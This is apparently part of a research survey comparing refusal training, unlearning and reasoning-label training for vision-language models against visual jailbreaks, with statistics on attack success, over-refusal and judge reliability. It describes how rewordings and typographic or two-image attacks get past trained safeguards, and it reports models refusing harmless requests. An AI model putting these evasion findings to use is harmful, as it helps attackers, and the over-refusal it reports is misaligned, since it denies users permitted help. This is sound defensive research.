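The two groups also disagree about whether fine-tuning makes the answers less useful. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4V compare reference answers with LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to VLGuard's harmless questions. The model won 18.82% of the time before post-hoc fine-tuning and 18.96% afterwards. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge on the same part of VLGuard and found a significant drop.

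### The blank-image test

Ding and colleagues took harmless requests from the safe half of MSSBench and gave each one to VLGuard-trained models with its related picture, with a plain white picture, and with no picture. The table shows how often the models refused.

| VLGuard-trained model | Related picture | White picture | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.57% | 42.15% | 17.62% |
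| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.50% | 48.65% | 37.95% |

Qwen2-VL refused harmless requests more than twice as often with a blank white picture as with no picture. The researchers conclude that VLGuard training makes models too cautious about visual input. That explanation fits Qwen2-VL better than InternVL2.5, which refused 37.95% of the harmless requests even without a picture.

The test did not measure how often the original models refuse when given a white picture. In Zhang and colleagues' blank-image study, a blank picture raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests from 50.3% to 77.6% without any VLGuard training. Some of the white picture's effect could therefore come from the original model. Most of the over-refusal must come from the training, because both original models responded appropriately to more than 99% of the safe cases with their related pictures.

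These two models also seem to have been trained without the 5,000 ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues add in post-hoc fine-tuning to limit over-refusal. Ding and colleagues describe their training data as 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones. The results may therefore exaggerate how much the full VLGuard recipe makes models over-refuse.

Models trained on VLGuard also refuse questions that have nothing to do with safety. On MMT-Bench's multi-image questions, for example, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 62.90% to 45.79% after VLGuard training. Ding and colleagues examined their VLGuard-trained models' failures and found that most of the answers began with "I'm sorry".

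### Can the models tell safe from unsafe?

MSSBench pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene, so it can separate real discrimination from general caution. Let $S$ be the percentage of safe cases that a model handles appropriately, usually by helping, and $U$ the percentage of unsafe cases that it handles appropriately, by refusing or warning. A simple score is

$$D = S + U - 100$$

A model that refuses 60% of all cases at random has $U = 60$ and $S = 40$, so $D = 0$. Random refusal at any other rate also gives $D = 0$, while a perfect model scores 100. Ding and colleagues report only the two accuracies, so $D$ is calculated from them here. For Qwen2-VL-7B, $D$ is $99.23 + 4.98 - 100 = 4.2$ before VLGuard training and $64.37 + 62.07 - 100 = 26.4$ afterwards.

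| Model | Safe accuracy, before → after | Unsafe accuracy, before → after | $D$, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.67% → 95.33% | 2.67% → 10.00% | 2.3 → 5.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.23% → 64.37% | 4.98% → 62.07% | 4.2 → 26.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 99.67% → 63.33% | 3.00% → 60.33% | 2.7 → 23.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 96.00% → 78.67% | 19.67% → 30.33% | 15.7 → 9.0 |

The trained Qwen2-VL over-refused heavily, but it refused or warned more often in unsafe situations than in safe ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. It handled 64% of the safe cases appropriately, whereas a model that refused 62% of all cases indiscriminately would have handled only 38% of the safe ones appropriately. Ding and colleagues argue that the trained Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 had not learned to recognize harmful intent, because their accuracy was similar in safe and unsafe situations, but indiscriminate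 refusal would not produce this pattern.

The same figures roughly indicate how much of the resistance could be over-refusal. Qwen2-VL responded cautiously to 62.07% of the unsafe cases and 35.63% of the safe ones. If it had treated unsafe cases like safe ones, it would still have responded cautiously to 35.63% of them, which is 57% of its measured resistance. For InternVL2.5 the share is 61%. These shares may be slightly too high, because MSSBench can mark a helpful answer to a safe request as wrong if it includes a warning. Ding and colleagues found this with another of their models, which gave tennis advice but added safety tips because the picture showed a young child.

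A higher $D$ also doesn't prove that training made the models better at telling the cases apart. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is so high that the model almost never refuses, $D$ will be close to zero even if the unsafe cases get higher scores. Lowering the threshold can then raise $D$ without any change in the scores.

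Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If only the threshold moves, $d'$ stays the same. On MSSBench, with warnings counted as refusals, $d'$ goes from about 0.71 to 0.67 for Qwen2-VL after VLGuard training, and from 0.72 to 0.60 for InternVL2.5. The values before training are very uncertain, because the original models seem to have made only one or two mistakes on safe cases. Still, these results don't suggest that the training improved discrimination, and it seems mostly to have lowered the threshold.

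The blank-image study supports the same conclusion. With a blank picture attached, the VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B refused far more requests, both harmful and harmless, than the version trained without refusal data. But the two models distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well, each with a $d'$ of about 1.1. The requests were entirely in text, so this comparison provides little evidence about visual attacks.

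### Over-refusal depends on the test set

The version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with mixed VLGuard fine-tuning has very different over-refusal rates on different sets of harmless requests.

| Harmless requests | Refused without refusal data | Refused after mixed VLGuard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard test set, with pictures | 0.36% | 4.48% |
| XSTest, text only | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| OR-Bench, text only | 20.9% | 56.8% |
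| SPA-VL, with pictures | 14.72% | 68.68% |
| OR-Bench, with a blank picture | 4.8% | 71.9% |

The comparison model is the original LLaVA for every test except OR-Bench, which uses a LLaVA trained on data with the harmful examples removed. The results vary partly because the tests differ in difficulty. XSTest and OR-Bench deliberately use harmless requests that sound risky, while VLGuard's harmless test requests are easier for this model because they closely resemble those it learned to answer.

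The training can therefore look selective on one test set and indiscriminate on another. On VLGuard, the model refused 99.77% of the harmful requests and 4.48% of the harmless ones, so over-refusal could explain less than 5% of its resistance. On SPA-VL, it refused 68.68% of the harmless requests and at most 85.66% of the harmful ones, since 14.34% of attacks succeeded. By the same reasoning, over-refusal could explain at least 80% of its refusals of harmful requests there. However, the original model also refused 14.72% of SPA-VL's harmless requests, so some of them may be borderline.

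MOSSBench tests over-refusal more directly, with 300 harmless requests that pair text with pictures. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) described it as the only dataset of its kind then available. Lower scores are better. VLGuard training raised InternVL2.5-8B's score from 5.67 to 87.33, while text-only safety training raised it to 26.67. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a similar result by Rong and colleagues: VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate from 21.0% to 95.0%.

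Such extreme rates are avoidable. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mix of refusals and the original model's answers to harmless requests, and its refusal rate on MOSSBench rose only from 15.3% to 24.7%. The fine-tuned model refused at most 3.7% of the paper's own harmless requests, so an over-refusal test taken from the same sources as the training data was again too easy.

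Adding 5,000 ordinary training examples also removed most of the extra refusals that VLGuard alone had caused on XSTest. LLaVA-1.5-7B then refused 19.2% of the harmless questions, less than the 26.0% refused by Vicuna-7B, the language model it is built on.

Here the training seems to have improved discrimination. $D$ on XSTest, calculated from Zong and colleagues' results, was 64.7 for the original LLaVA, 41.6 after training on VLGuard alone, and 74.8 with the ordinary examples added. Between the original and the final model, $d'$ rose from about 2.0 to 2.4. This shows that refusal fine-tuning can do more than lower the threshold, but not that the model became better at recognizing harm in images, because XSTest has no pictures.

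### Disagreement between judges

Researchers usually score answers by searching for refusal phrases or by asking another model whether the answer is harmful, and both methods misclassify some answers. VLGuard's list of refusal phrases includes "self-care", "positivity" and "harm reduction", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. *Compositional Unalignment* therefore treats over-refusal rates based on this list as upper limits. The list can also make a model look safer than it is, because a harmful answer that contains one of these phrases counts as a failed attack.

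A phrase search can also miss refusals. Guo and colleagues gave the text-only model Qwen2.5-14B harmful VLGuard requests, first alone and then with captions of the pictures. Its measured ASR rose from 11.1% to 79.9% with the captions. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had often declined in words that were not on the search list.

Model judges can mislabel harmful answers as safe. When Zong and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B for a fake product review to manipulate sales, it wrote an enthusiastic review of a smartphone. Llama-Guard classified the answer as safe, perhaps because the review looks harmless by itself. Partly because of such cases, the researchers chose refusal phrases as their main measure.

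Guo and colleagues compared the two methods answer by answer using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the kappa values were negative or close to zero.

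Near-chance agreement on individual answers is compatible with Zong and colleagues' finding that the two methods gave broadly similar overall ASRs, such as 90.4% and 88.8% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep. Suppose two judges each mark 5 of 100 answers as successful attacks, but choose different answers. They agree on 90 answers, and chance would give 90.5, so kappa is about −0.05, yet both report an ASR of 5%. Near-chance agreement does mean, however, that at least one method is often wrong about which answers are harmful.

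Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two methods measure different things. An off-topic answer is neither a refusal nor harmful, so a phrase search counts it as a successful attack and a harm classifier does not. In the blank-image study, Zhang and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions for recognizing refusals, and their labels matched on 95.3% of 85,927 answers.

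Phrase searches can also count an answer as a refusal because it contains an apology. Guo and colleagues showed this by instructing models to answer each question and then add "I'm sorry". The measured ASR on FigStep fell close to zero for all three models tested. On MM-Vet, a general test with only harmless questions, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, but InternVL2's accuracy fell only slightly, so it was still answering the questions.

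This flaw does not explain the zero scores after VLGuard training, because Llama-Guard also flagged none of the trained LLaVA models' answers to FigStep as harmful. It could matter in studies that check for refusals first and send only the remaining answers to a model judge, as Chen and colleagues did. If the first check searches for refusal phrases, a complete harmful answer that includes an apology never reaches the judge.

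### One model, several baselines

Measurements of the original LLaVA-1.5-13B's FigStep ASR range from 50.0% (Ding and colleagues) to 92.9% (Zong and colleagues). Guo and colleagues report 53.2% in their comparison of untrained models, but the same paper also lists 92.9% and 70.47%, taken from earlier papers on defences.

The baseline matters most when a defence works only partly. If ASR after training is 40%, the relative reduction is 57% from a baseline of 92.9%, but only 20% from a baseline of 50.0%. A fall to zero is a 100% reduction from either baseline. Partial reductions are comparable only when the same researchers measured both rates in the same way.

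### What can an ASR of zero rule out?

FigStep has 500 questions, and no successes in 500 attempts does not prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

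For $n = 500$, $p$ is about 0.6%. For 50 attempts, which Chen and colleagues seem to have used for FigStep, it is about 5.8%. Even a 0.6% success rate per attempt can matter to a persistent attacker, because 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time.

The 0.6% limit also assumes that the judge detects every successful jailbreak. If it misses half of them, the limit rises to about 1.2%, and if it always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, a count of zero gives no information about that kind.

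The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. FigStep's 500 images share one layout and one accompanying message, so more images of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty without testing anything new. For example, FigStep's zero success rate on Chen and colleagues' VLGuard-trained model did not hold when the accompanying message changed.

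## Does unlearning generalize better than refusal training?

Unlearning beat refusal training when researchers gave both the same FigStep images, and on harmful requests reworded to begin with "What". These results are weak evidence that unlearning generalizes better to unseen attack styles. In the FigStep comparison, the refusal-trained model had not properly learned its training data, and many of the unlearned models' "safe" answers were off topic or meaningless.

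### The argument for unlearning

Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that refusal training leads to memorization because its target is fixed. If the model tends to comply, the refusal may start out very unlikely, and training the model to produce it is an abrupt change.

Refusal training computes its loss only on the words of the refusal, so it does not directly change what the model writes after a harmful beginning. If an attack gets the model to start complying, each harmful word makes the next one more likely.

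Unlearning lowers the probability of harmful answers. Its loss covers every token of such an answer, each predicted from the harmful tokens before it, so the model also learns to abandon a harmful answer it has already started. A harmful answer is much the same whether the request came as text or as an image, so if training makes that answer unlikely, the form of the request may matter less.

The loss that Chakraborty and colleagues used has three parts:

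$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the usual language-model loss on a harmful answer. The minus sign means that training increases this loss, a method called gradient ascent. The second part, $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$, is the usual loss on a fixed refusal. The third keeps the model close to the original on ordinary inputs. For each next token it is

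$$\ell_{\text{normal}} = \sum_{w} p_0(w) \ln \frac{p_0(w)}{p(w)}$$

where $p_0(w)$ and $p(w)$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to token $w$. If the original model gives "red" 0.8 and "blue" 0.2, and the trained model gives each 0.5, this part is about 0.19. It is zero when the two models agree.

The loss therefore combines refusal training with a term that makes harmful answers less likely. Like refusal training, this term depends on the training prompts, since $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ measures how likely a harmful answer is after a particular prompt. A model could reduce that likelihood by recognizing the prompt, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the effect will carry over to other inputs.

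### The same images with two objectives

Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep with each objective. Unlearning also needs harmful answers, which they took from the original model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Jailbreak in Pieces, the compositional attack, as scored by Llama Guard. The original model's ASR was 75.69%.

| Harmful training data | Refusal training | Unlearning |
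|---|---|---|
| FigStep images | 61.11% | 28.47% |
| JailBreakV images and text | 7.86% | not tested |
| Text only | not tested | 7.52% |

With the FigStep data, the attack success rate after unlearning was less than half the rate after refusal training. The gap was similar on LLaVA-1.6, with 26.84% for unlearning and 53.31% for refusal training. Measuring attack success by searching responses for refusal phrases gave higher rates, but unlearning still did better, with 43.75% against 89.58% for refusal training on LLaVA-1.5.

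However, the two models had not learned their training data equally well. In the human scores, the ASR on FigStep itself was 4.61% after unlearning and 30.76% after refusal training. A fair test of generalization would compare two models that both reliably refuse their training images.

The human scores don't fit the memorization argument well either. Refusal training reduced the ASR by 43% on FigStep, which the model had seen, and by 64% on Jailbreak in Pieces, which it had not. A model that had memorized its prompts should improve most on the ones it had seen. The samples are small, so the difference may be noise, but the scores show no sign of memorization.

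The choice of data mattered more than the choice of objective. Refusal training on JailBreakV did almost as well as text-only unlearning. The text-only data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful questions and answers that covers different harms from FigStep. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms matters much more than whether the data include images.

The experiment did not include refusal training on the same text, so it can't show how much training the model away from harmful answers contributed to the 7.52%. Training on refusals alone can sometimes transfer from text to images, as Ding and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5-13B.

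Text-only unlearning is still a good example of transfer to an unseen visual style, because its training data contained no images. The result was nearly the same under both judging methods, at 7.97% by phrase search and 7.69% by human scoring. The image encoder stayed frozen during training, so changes to the image vectors cannot explain why the attack failed.

The unlearned model also kept its accuracy on short questions about photographs, scoring 68.54% compared with 68.17% originally. But like the JailBreakV-trained model, it may have learned to refuse any request for instructions about a picture.

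Text-only unlearning lowered answer quality on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model trained to predict human preferences gave the original LLaVA-1.5 an average score of 0.49 on the test questions and the unlearned version 0.31. On LLaVA-1.6 the score fell only from 1.25 to 1.20. Refusal training on JailBreakV also lowered LLaVA-1.5's score, to 0.27. Text-only unlearning took 2.2 hours, compared with about 14 for each run with images.

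### How NPO and RMU work

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. When it lowers a token's probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, which rises from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest on harmful words that the model has almost stopped producing, which can damage its other abilities. When *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient ascent alone to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 15.3.

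In *Safety Mirage*, Chen and colleagues used two methods that limit this problem. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the trained model's probability for an unsafe example $x$, written $\pi_\theta(x)$, with the original model's, $\pi_0(x)$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ was 0.6. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the strength of the push relative to gradient ascent is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. It starts at 1 and falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the example, to 0.40 when the example is ten times less likely and 0.12 when it is a hundred times less likely.

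Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. It trains the activations that an unsafe example produces in certain layers, $M_\theta(x)$, to match a random vector $v$ multiplied by a constant $c$:

$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert M_\theta(x) - c \cdot v \rVert^2$$

The researchers used layers 4, 5 and 6 and set $c$ to 10. Each unsafe example was a VLGuard request joined to a harmful answer. After training, the later layers receive something close to a meaningless vector instead of the content of the request, so the model has little to base a harmful answer on.

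For both methods, the researchers also trained the model in the ordinary way on LLaVA's data and VLGuard's helpful answers, and added a term to keep it close to the original on those examples. For RMU, this term is the squared distance between the new and original activations.

Chen and colleagues call the approach "label-free" because neither method uses refusals as targets. They argue that this keeps the model from linking superficial features to refusals. But they still sort the data into unsafe examples and examples to retain, and that sorting works as a label. To scramble one group and preserve the other, the model must tell them apart, and the opening words of VLGuard's requests still help it do so. Unlearning may weaken such shortcuts in practice, but its loss doesn't prevent the model from learning them.

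### Results on reworded requests

The shortcut had much less effect after unlearning. The table gives the ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original wording, then the ASR when an attack counts as successful if any of three rewordings beginning with "What" succeeds. All training used VLGuard.

| Training | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25% → 90.27% | 48.81% → 91.27% | 62% → 86% |
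| Refusals (mixed fine-tuning) | 0.23% → 54.98% | 0.60% → 48.81% | 0% → 20% |
| NPO | 2.49% → 12.92% | 4.76% → 20.24% | 6% → 12% |
| RMU | 1.29% → 10.18% | 2.98% → 17.26% | 4% → 10% |

Refusal training gave the lowest ASR on all three tests with the original wording, but unlearning gave the lowest after rewording. The advantage on MM-SafetyBench is large. The FigStep test apparently used only 50 images, so the gap there between RMU and refusal training is about five attacks and could easily be chance.

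These results show that unlearning holds up better than refusal training when the accompanying text changes. But refusal training did at least as well on the unchanged FigStep and MM-SafetyBench images, so the results don't show that unlearning resists new visual styles better.

The unlearned models also over-refused much less than the refusal-trained model. When harmless VLGuard requests began with "Share", the RMU model refused 7.56% of them and the NPO model 11.69%, compared with 91.76% for the refusal-trained model. On SPA-VL, which none of these models had trained on, the RMU model refused 18.11% of the harmless requests in their original wording. The refusal-trained model refused 68.68%, and the original model 14.72%.

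RMU still gave some of the benefit with a random tenth of the unsafe examples. Its ASR was 7.51% on VLGuard's original requests and 22.12% after three rewordings. The 22.12% is more than double the result with all the data, but less than half of refusal training's 54.98%.

### Irrelevant answers as a form of safety

The RMU model became safer mainly by not answering the question. Chen and colleagues sorted responses to VLGuard's harmful requests into relevant answers, irrelevant answers and refusals, and counted the relevant answers as successful attacks. The "reworded" rows use a single rewording.

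| Training and wording | Relevant | Irrelevant | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, original | 0.23% | 0% | 99.77% |
| Refusals, reworded | 24.66% | 5.20% | 70.14% |
| NPO, original | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% |
| NPO, reworded | 6.99% | 48.72% | 44.29% |
| RMU, original | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% |
| RMU, reworded | 5.06% | 89.29% | 5.65% |

The RMU model refused the original requests 4.75% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained model (5.66%). The NPO model refused about half the time, although its training had no refusal target. When training made the usual answer less likely, a refusal may often have been the next most likely response.

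An irrelevant answer stops an attacker from getting help, but it leaves an honest user with no explanation and can't warn someone who is about to do something dangerous. It also makes failures harder to spot, because an off-topic answer looks much the same whether the model detected harm or misread the picture.

The scoring can make a model that produces gibberish look safe. The judge is instructed to classify vague, badly written or nonsensical answers as irrelevant, so such a model would have an ASR near zero. Its over-refusal rate would also be low, because answering a harmless request with gibberish doesn't count as a refusal. RMU's low over-refusal rates therefore don't prove that it answered harmless requests well.

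The model kept most of its accuracy on other tests. Its accuracy fell from 78.53% to 77.04% on VQA-v2 and from 69.51% to 67.68% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. But these questions look very different from the harmful training requests. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would be a harder test, and the researchers could score the model's responses for helpfulness as well as refusal.

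### Unlearning can also latch on to prompts

*SafeEraser* tests four unlearning methods on LLaVA-1.5, three based on gradient ascent and one that teaches a fixed refusal. The harmful examples used for training pair a dangerous image with a question whose wording doesn't reveal the danger, so the model has to use the picture. On harmful examples held out from training, all four methods reduced the 7B model's ASR from 64.5% to between 0% and 1.6%.

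The researchers then asked the training questions about harmless pictures. All four versions of the 7B model failed to answer in every case, and the 13B versions failed in 98.6% to 100% of cases. *SafeEraser* calls this a refusal rate, but it presumably counts meaningless answers as refusals, because the gradient-ascent models never refused the held-out harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the models had forgotten the prompts rather than the harmful knowledge.

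This is direct evidence against the idea that pushing a model away from harmful answers avoids memorization. Models trained with either unlearning or refusal training learned to react to the question, probably because the questions from the harmful examples never appeared with a helpful answer. The version trained on a fixed refusal also kept its general abilities best, with an average benchmark score of 63.7, compared with 15.3 to 37.7 for the three gradient-ascent versions.

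Adding the same questions with harmless pictures and helpful answers to the training data reduced the failure rate on harmless pictures to between 27% and 32% for both objectives. That is still far too high for ordinary use, but the drop suggests that matched harmless examples matter more than whether the loss contains a refusal.

### Later tests of text-only unlearning

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated text-only unlearning with the same three-part loss, weighted the same way, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and two VLMs that connect images to the language model differently, InstructBLIP-7B and IDEFICS-9B. They trained the models on harmful text alone, then tested them on FigStep and a new set of typographic images with more varied requests. Some of these requests had an academic or fictional framing, and others used another language or encoded text.

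| Model | FigStep before, no refusal phrase | FigStep after, no refusal phrase | Varied images after, no refusal phrase | Varied images after, flagged by Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.6% | 0.9% | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 96.6% | 4.4% | 57.7% | 19.2% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 92.6% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 39.4% |

Text-only unlearning clearly carried over to FigStep, but not reliably to other images of text. Balaji and colleagues overstate the result when they say that attackers can recover 58% to 69% of the harmful behaviour. Those figures also count confused answers, and models of this size probably can't decode some of the encoded requests.

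The true share of harmful answers may be higher than the share Llama Guard 4 flagged. The classifier missed 49% of the answers that human raters considered harmful, and 74% of those from unlearned models. It also missed some partial compliance, so it is poorly suited to evaluating a method that often produces unusual answers.

The varied images changed both the wording and the appearance of the requests. Without results for the same requests as plain text, it isn't clear which change weakened the protection. The researchers also report no results for the original models on these images, so the size of the remaining benefit is unknown.

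Unlearning transferred less well in the opposite direction, from image-text prompts to plain text. After unlearning on JailBreakV's image-text prompts, LLaVA failed to refuse only 0.3% of similar prompts, but 40.3% of 72 text-only requests. A few of those requests are about lawful activities, so a good model doesn't need to refuse them all. Still, if unlearning removed harmful answers regardless of the form of the request, it should have worked better on plain text.

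The rate on the text requests was 3.1% for InstructBLIP and 31.9% for IDEFICS. Balaji and colleagues attribute such differences to how each model combines images and text. But a second IDEFICS run with what seems to be the same setup gave 4.2%, so one run per model is not enough to support that explanation.

Their proposed improvement, CrossInf, applies unlearning only to the parts of the language model that most affect transfer between text and images. Llama Guard 4 then flagged none of the answers to the varied typographic images. The share of answers without a refusal phrase fell to 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS, but the researchers chose the best setting for each model using these same test images. With the settings they used in the other experiments, the rates were 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%. InstructBLIP's 63.5% is worse than its 57.7% with ordinary unlearning.

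In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA after CrossInf answered a plainly harmful question by saying that it didn't know but that the user could surely find out on the internet. It then repeated the exchange seven times. Llama Guard 4 correctly rated the reply "safe" because it contained no harmful instructions, but few people would call it a good refusal.

None of the four studies optimized images against an unlearned model's own weights. Doing so would be an easy way to test the claim that unlearning can stop a harmful answer partway through. ImgJP would be a natural choice because it pushes a model to begin by agreeing. Chen and colleagues' optimized text string succeeded in only 2.26% of cases after RMU and 3.87% after NPO, but this too was only a transfer test.

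All four studies also used older models. They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP or IDEFICS, which date from 2023 and early 2024. Balaji and colleagues leave newer designs such as Qwen-VL and Gemini to future work.

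## Does training on reasoning about images generalize better?

Models trained to reason about an image before answering refuse fewer harmless requests than models trained on plain refusals. There is much less evidence that the reasoning helps them resist unseen attack styles. The best result on an unusual visual attack came from a model trained to check and revise its own answers, but most of its first answers to that attack were unsafe.

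### The argument for reasoning labels

Plain refusals often begin with the same words, which makes it easier for a model to learn shortcuts. A reasoning label is a longer target answer that describes the image, identifies what the user wants, explains the danger and then declines or gives a warning. Because the description differs for each image, the model can't predict it from an opening word or a familiar layout alone. A model that works out what a request means before deciding how to respond should also depend less on how the request is presented.

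Let $h$ be the event that the model's written reasoning identifies the harm in an input $x$. The chance of a refusal is then

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = P(h \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid h, x) + P(\text{not } h \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{not } h, x)$$

Suppose a model refuses 95% of attacks when its reasoning identifies the harm and 10% when it doesn't. If the reasoning identifies the harm in 90% of familiar attacks, the model would refuse 86.5% of them. If it identifies the harm in only 40% of attacks in a new style, the refusal rate would fall to 44%, even though the link between reasoning and refusal is as strong as before. Reasoning labels therefore help with a new style only if the model can still work out what the image means. The model could also ignore its reasoning when it answers, or rely on a shortcut when it writes the reasoning.

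### The same inputs with different labels

Ding and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on VLGuard. They kept its images, requests and 1,000 helpful answers, but had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, rewrite the 2,000 refusals. Each new answer analysed the input, explained why it was unsafe and ended with a safe response.

Each cell below gives the result with plain refusals, then with reasoning labels. The $d'$ column, calculated here from the MSSBench accuracies, measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe cases from safe ones.

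| Model | FigStep ASR | MSSBench, safe cases | MSSBench, unsafe cases | $d'$ | Multi-image questions (MMT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0% → 0% | 95.33% → 97.33% | 10.00% → 11.67% | 0.4 → 0.7 | 44.96% → 47.45% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0% → 0.20% | 64.37% → 91.19% | 62.07% → 22.99% | 0.7 → 0.6 | 45.79% → 61.75% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0% → 0.60% | 63.33% → 88.33% | 60.33% → 35.44% | 0.6 → 0.8 | 58.68% → 59.67% |
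| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 5.40% → 4.80% | 78.67% → 97.67% | 30.33% → 28.67% | 0.3 → 1.4 | 40.77% → 58.33% |

Reasoning labels clearly reduced over-refusal and restored much of the lost general ability. However, Qwen2-VL also handled far fewer unsafe cases appropriately, and its $d'$ hardly changed, so the labels seem mostly to have made it less cautious. The other three models became better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. MiMo-VL improved the most, although the size of its gain depends partly on a very small number of mistakes on safe cases.

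The comparison is cleanest for InternVL2.5, where both versions were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes. For Qwen2-VL, the researchers took the plain-refusal version from another group. Even for InternVL2.5, the reasoning labels were longer and came from a much larger model, so the improvement may partly come from better-written answers.

FigStep can't show which labels generalize better, because both kinds reduced its ASR to almost zero. A harder test would use an attack that still works after training on plain refusals.

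### Training on pairs of images

Ding and colleagues also built such a test, the Multi-Image Safety (MIS) dataset. Each request refers to two pictures that together create a danger. For example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom can turn a neutral question into a request for help with secret filming.

Language and vision models made the data by extracting unsafe elements from seven existing datasets and writing requests about pairs of objects. They then replaced the objects' names with references to pictures from an image generator. Human reviewers and GPT-4o sorted the results, putting examples whose text still revealed a dangerous intention into the training set of about 4,000. The 2,185 test examples have neutral text, so they lack a cue that was available in training. But they also use two images and were built the same way, so they differ less from the training data than a completely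 different attack would.

MIRage trains on the MIS training set plus 500 ordinary examples. InternVL2.5-78B wrote the target answers, which identify what is in both pictures, give reasoning about the danger and end with a safe response. On MIS's own test, MIRage reduced InternVL2.5-8B's ASR from 80.12% to 0.24% when the pictures showed something openly dangerous, and from 84.51% to 0.20% when they did not.

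Tests from other datasets are more informative. One of them, SIUO, has 167 pairs of requests and images that look harmless separately but call for caution together. The table gives InternVL2.5-8B's results.

| Test | No safety training | Text-only refusals | VLGuard with reasoning | MIRage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, ASR | 38.80% | 30.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 15.58% | 2.54% | 0.66% | 0.54% |
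| JailBreakV (small set), ASR | 18.57% | 6.37% | 3.67% | 3.21% |
| SIUO, safe responses | 24.85% | 20.61% | 64.23% | 71.26% |
| MSSBench, unsafe cases | 3.00% | 1.00% | 35.44% | 40.00% |

The FigStep result looks like transfer to an unseen style, since the MIS training data uses pairs of generated pictures rather than written requests. MM-SafetyBench is a weaker test of transfer because some of the unsafe elements in MIS came from it. MIRage did not make the model refuse everything. The model's average on five general tests rose slightly, from 60.47% to 61.30%, and its over-refusal score on MOSSBench was 20.33, compared with 87.33 after ordinary VLGuard training.

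To test whether the reasoning helped, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the MIS labels to begin with "I'm sorry" and trained another copy of the model on them. This copy resisted every attack in the MIS test and scored 68.26% on SIUO, close to MIRage's 71.26%. But it over-refused more, handling only 43.67% of MSSBench's safe cases appropriately, compared with 87.67% for MIRage, and its $d'$ was about 0.4 instead of 0.9. Reasoning labels made the model more selective but not more resistant. Some reasoning may have remained after the apology, in which case the order of the answer matters, because a model that begins with "I'm sorry" commits to a refusal before describing anything.

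The closest test of a held-out style took models trained on VLGuard's single images with reasoning labels and tested them on MIS's two-image requests. On the examples with openly dangerous pictures, ASR fell from 90.03% to 17.13% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 94.87% to 16.06% for MiniCPM-V 2.6 and from 81.25% to 12.36% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Text-only refusal training left higher rates, at 36.84%, 28.78% and 52.85% respectively. This is good evidence that the training carries over to a new layout. However, the comparison doesn't include these models trained on VLGuard with plain refusals, so how much the reasoning contributed is unknown.

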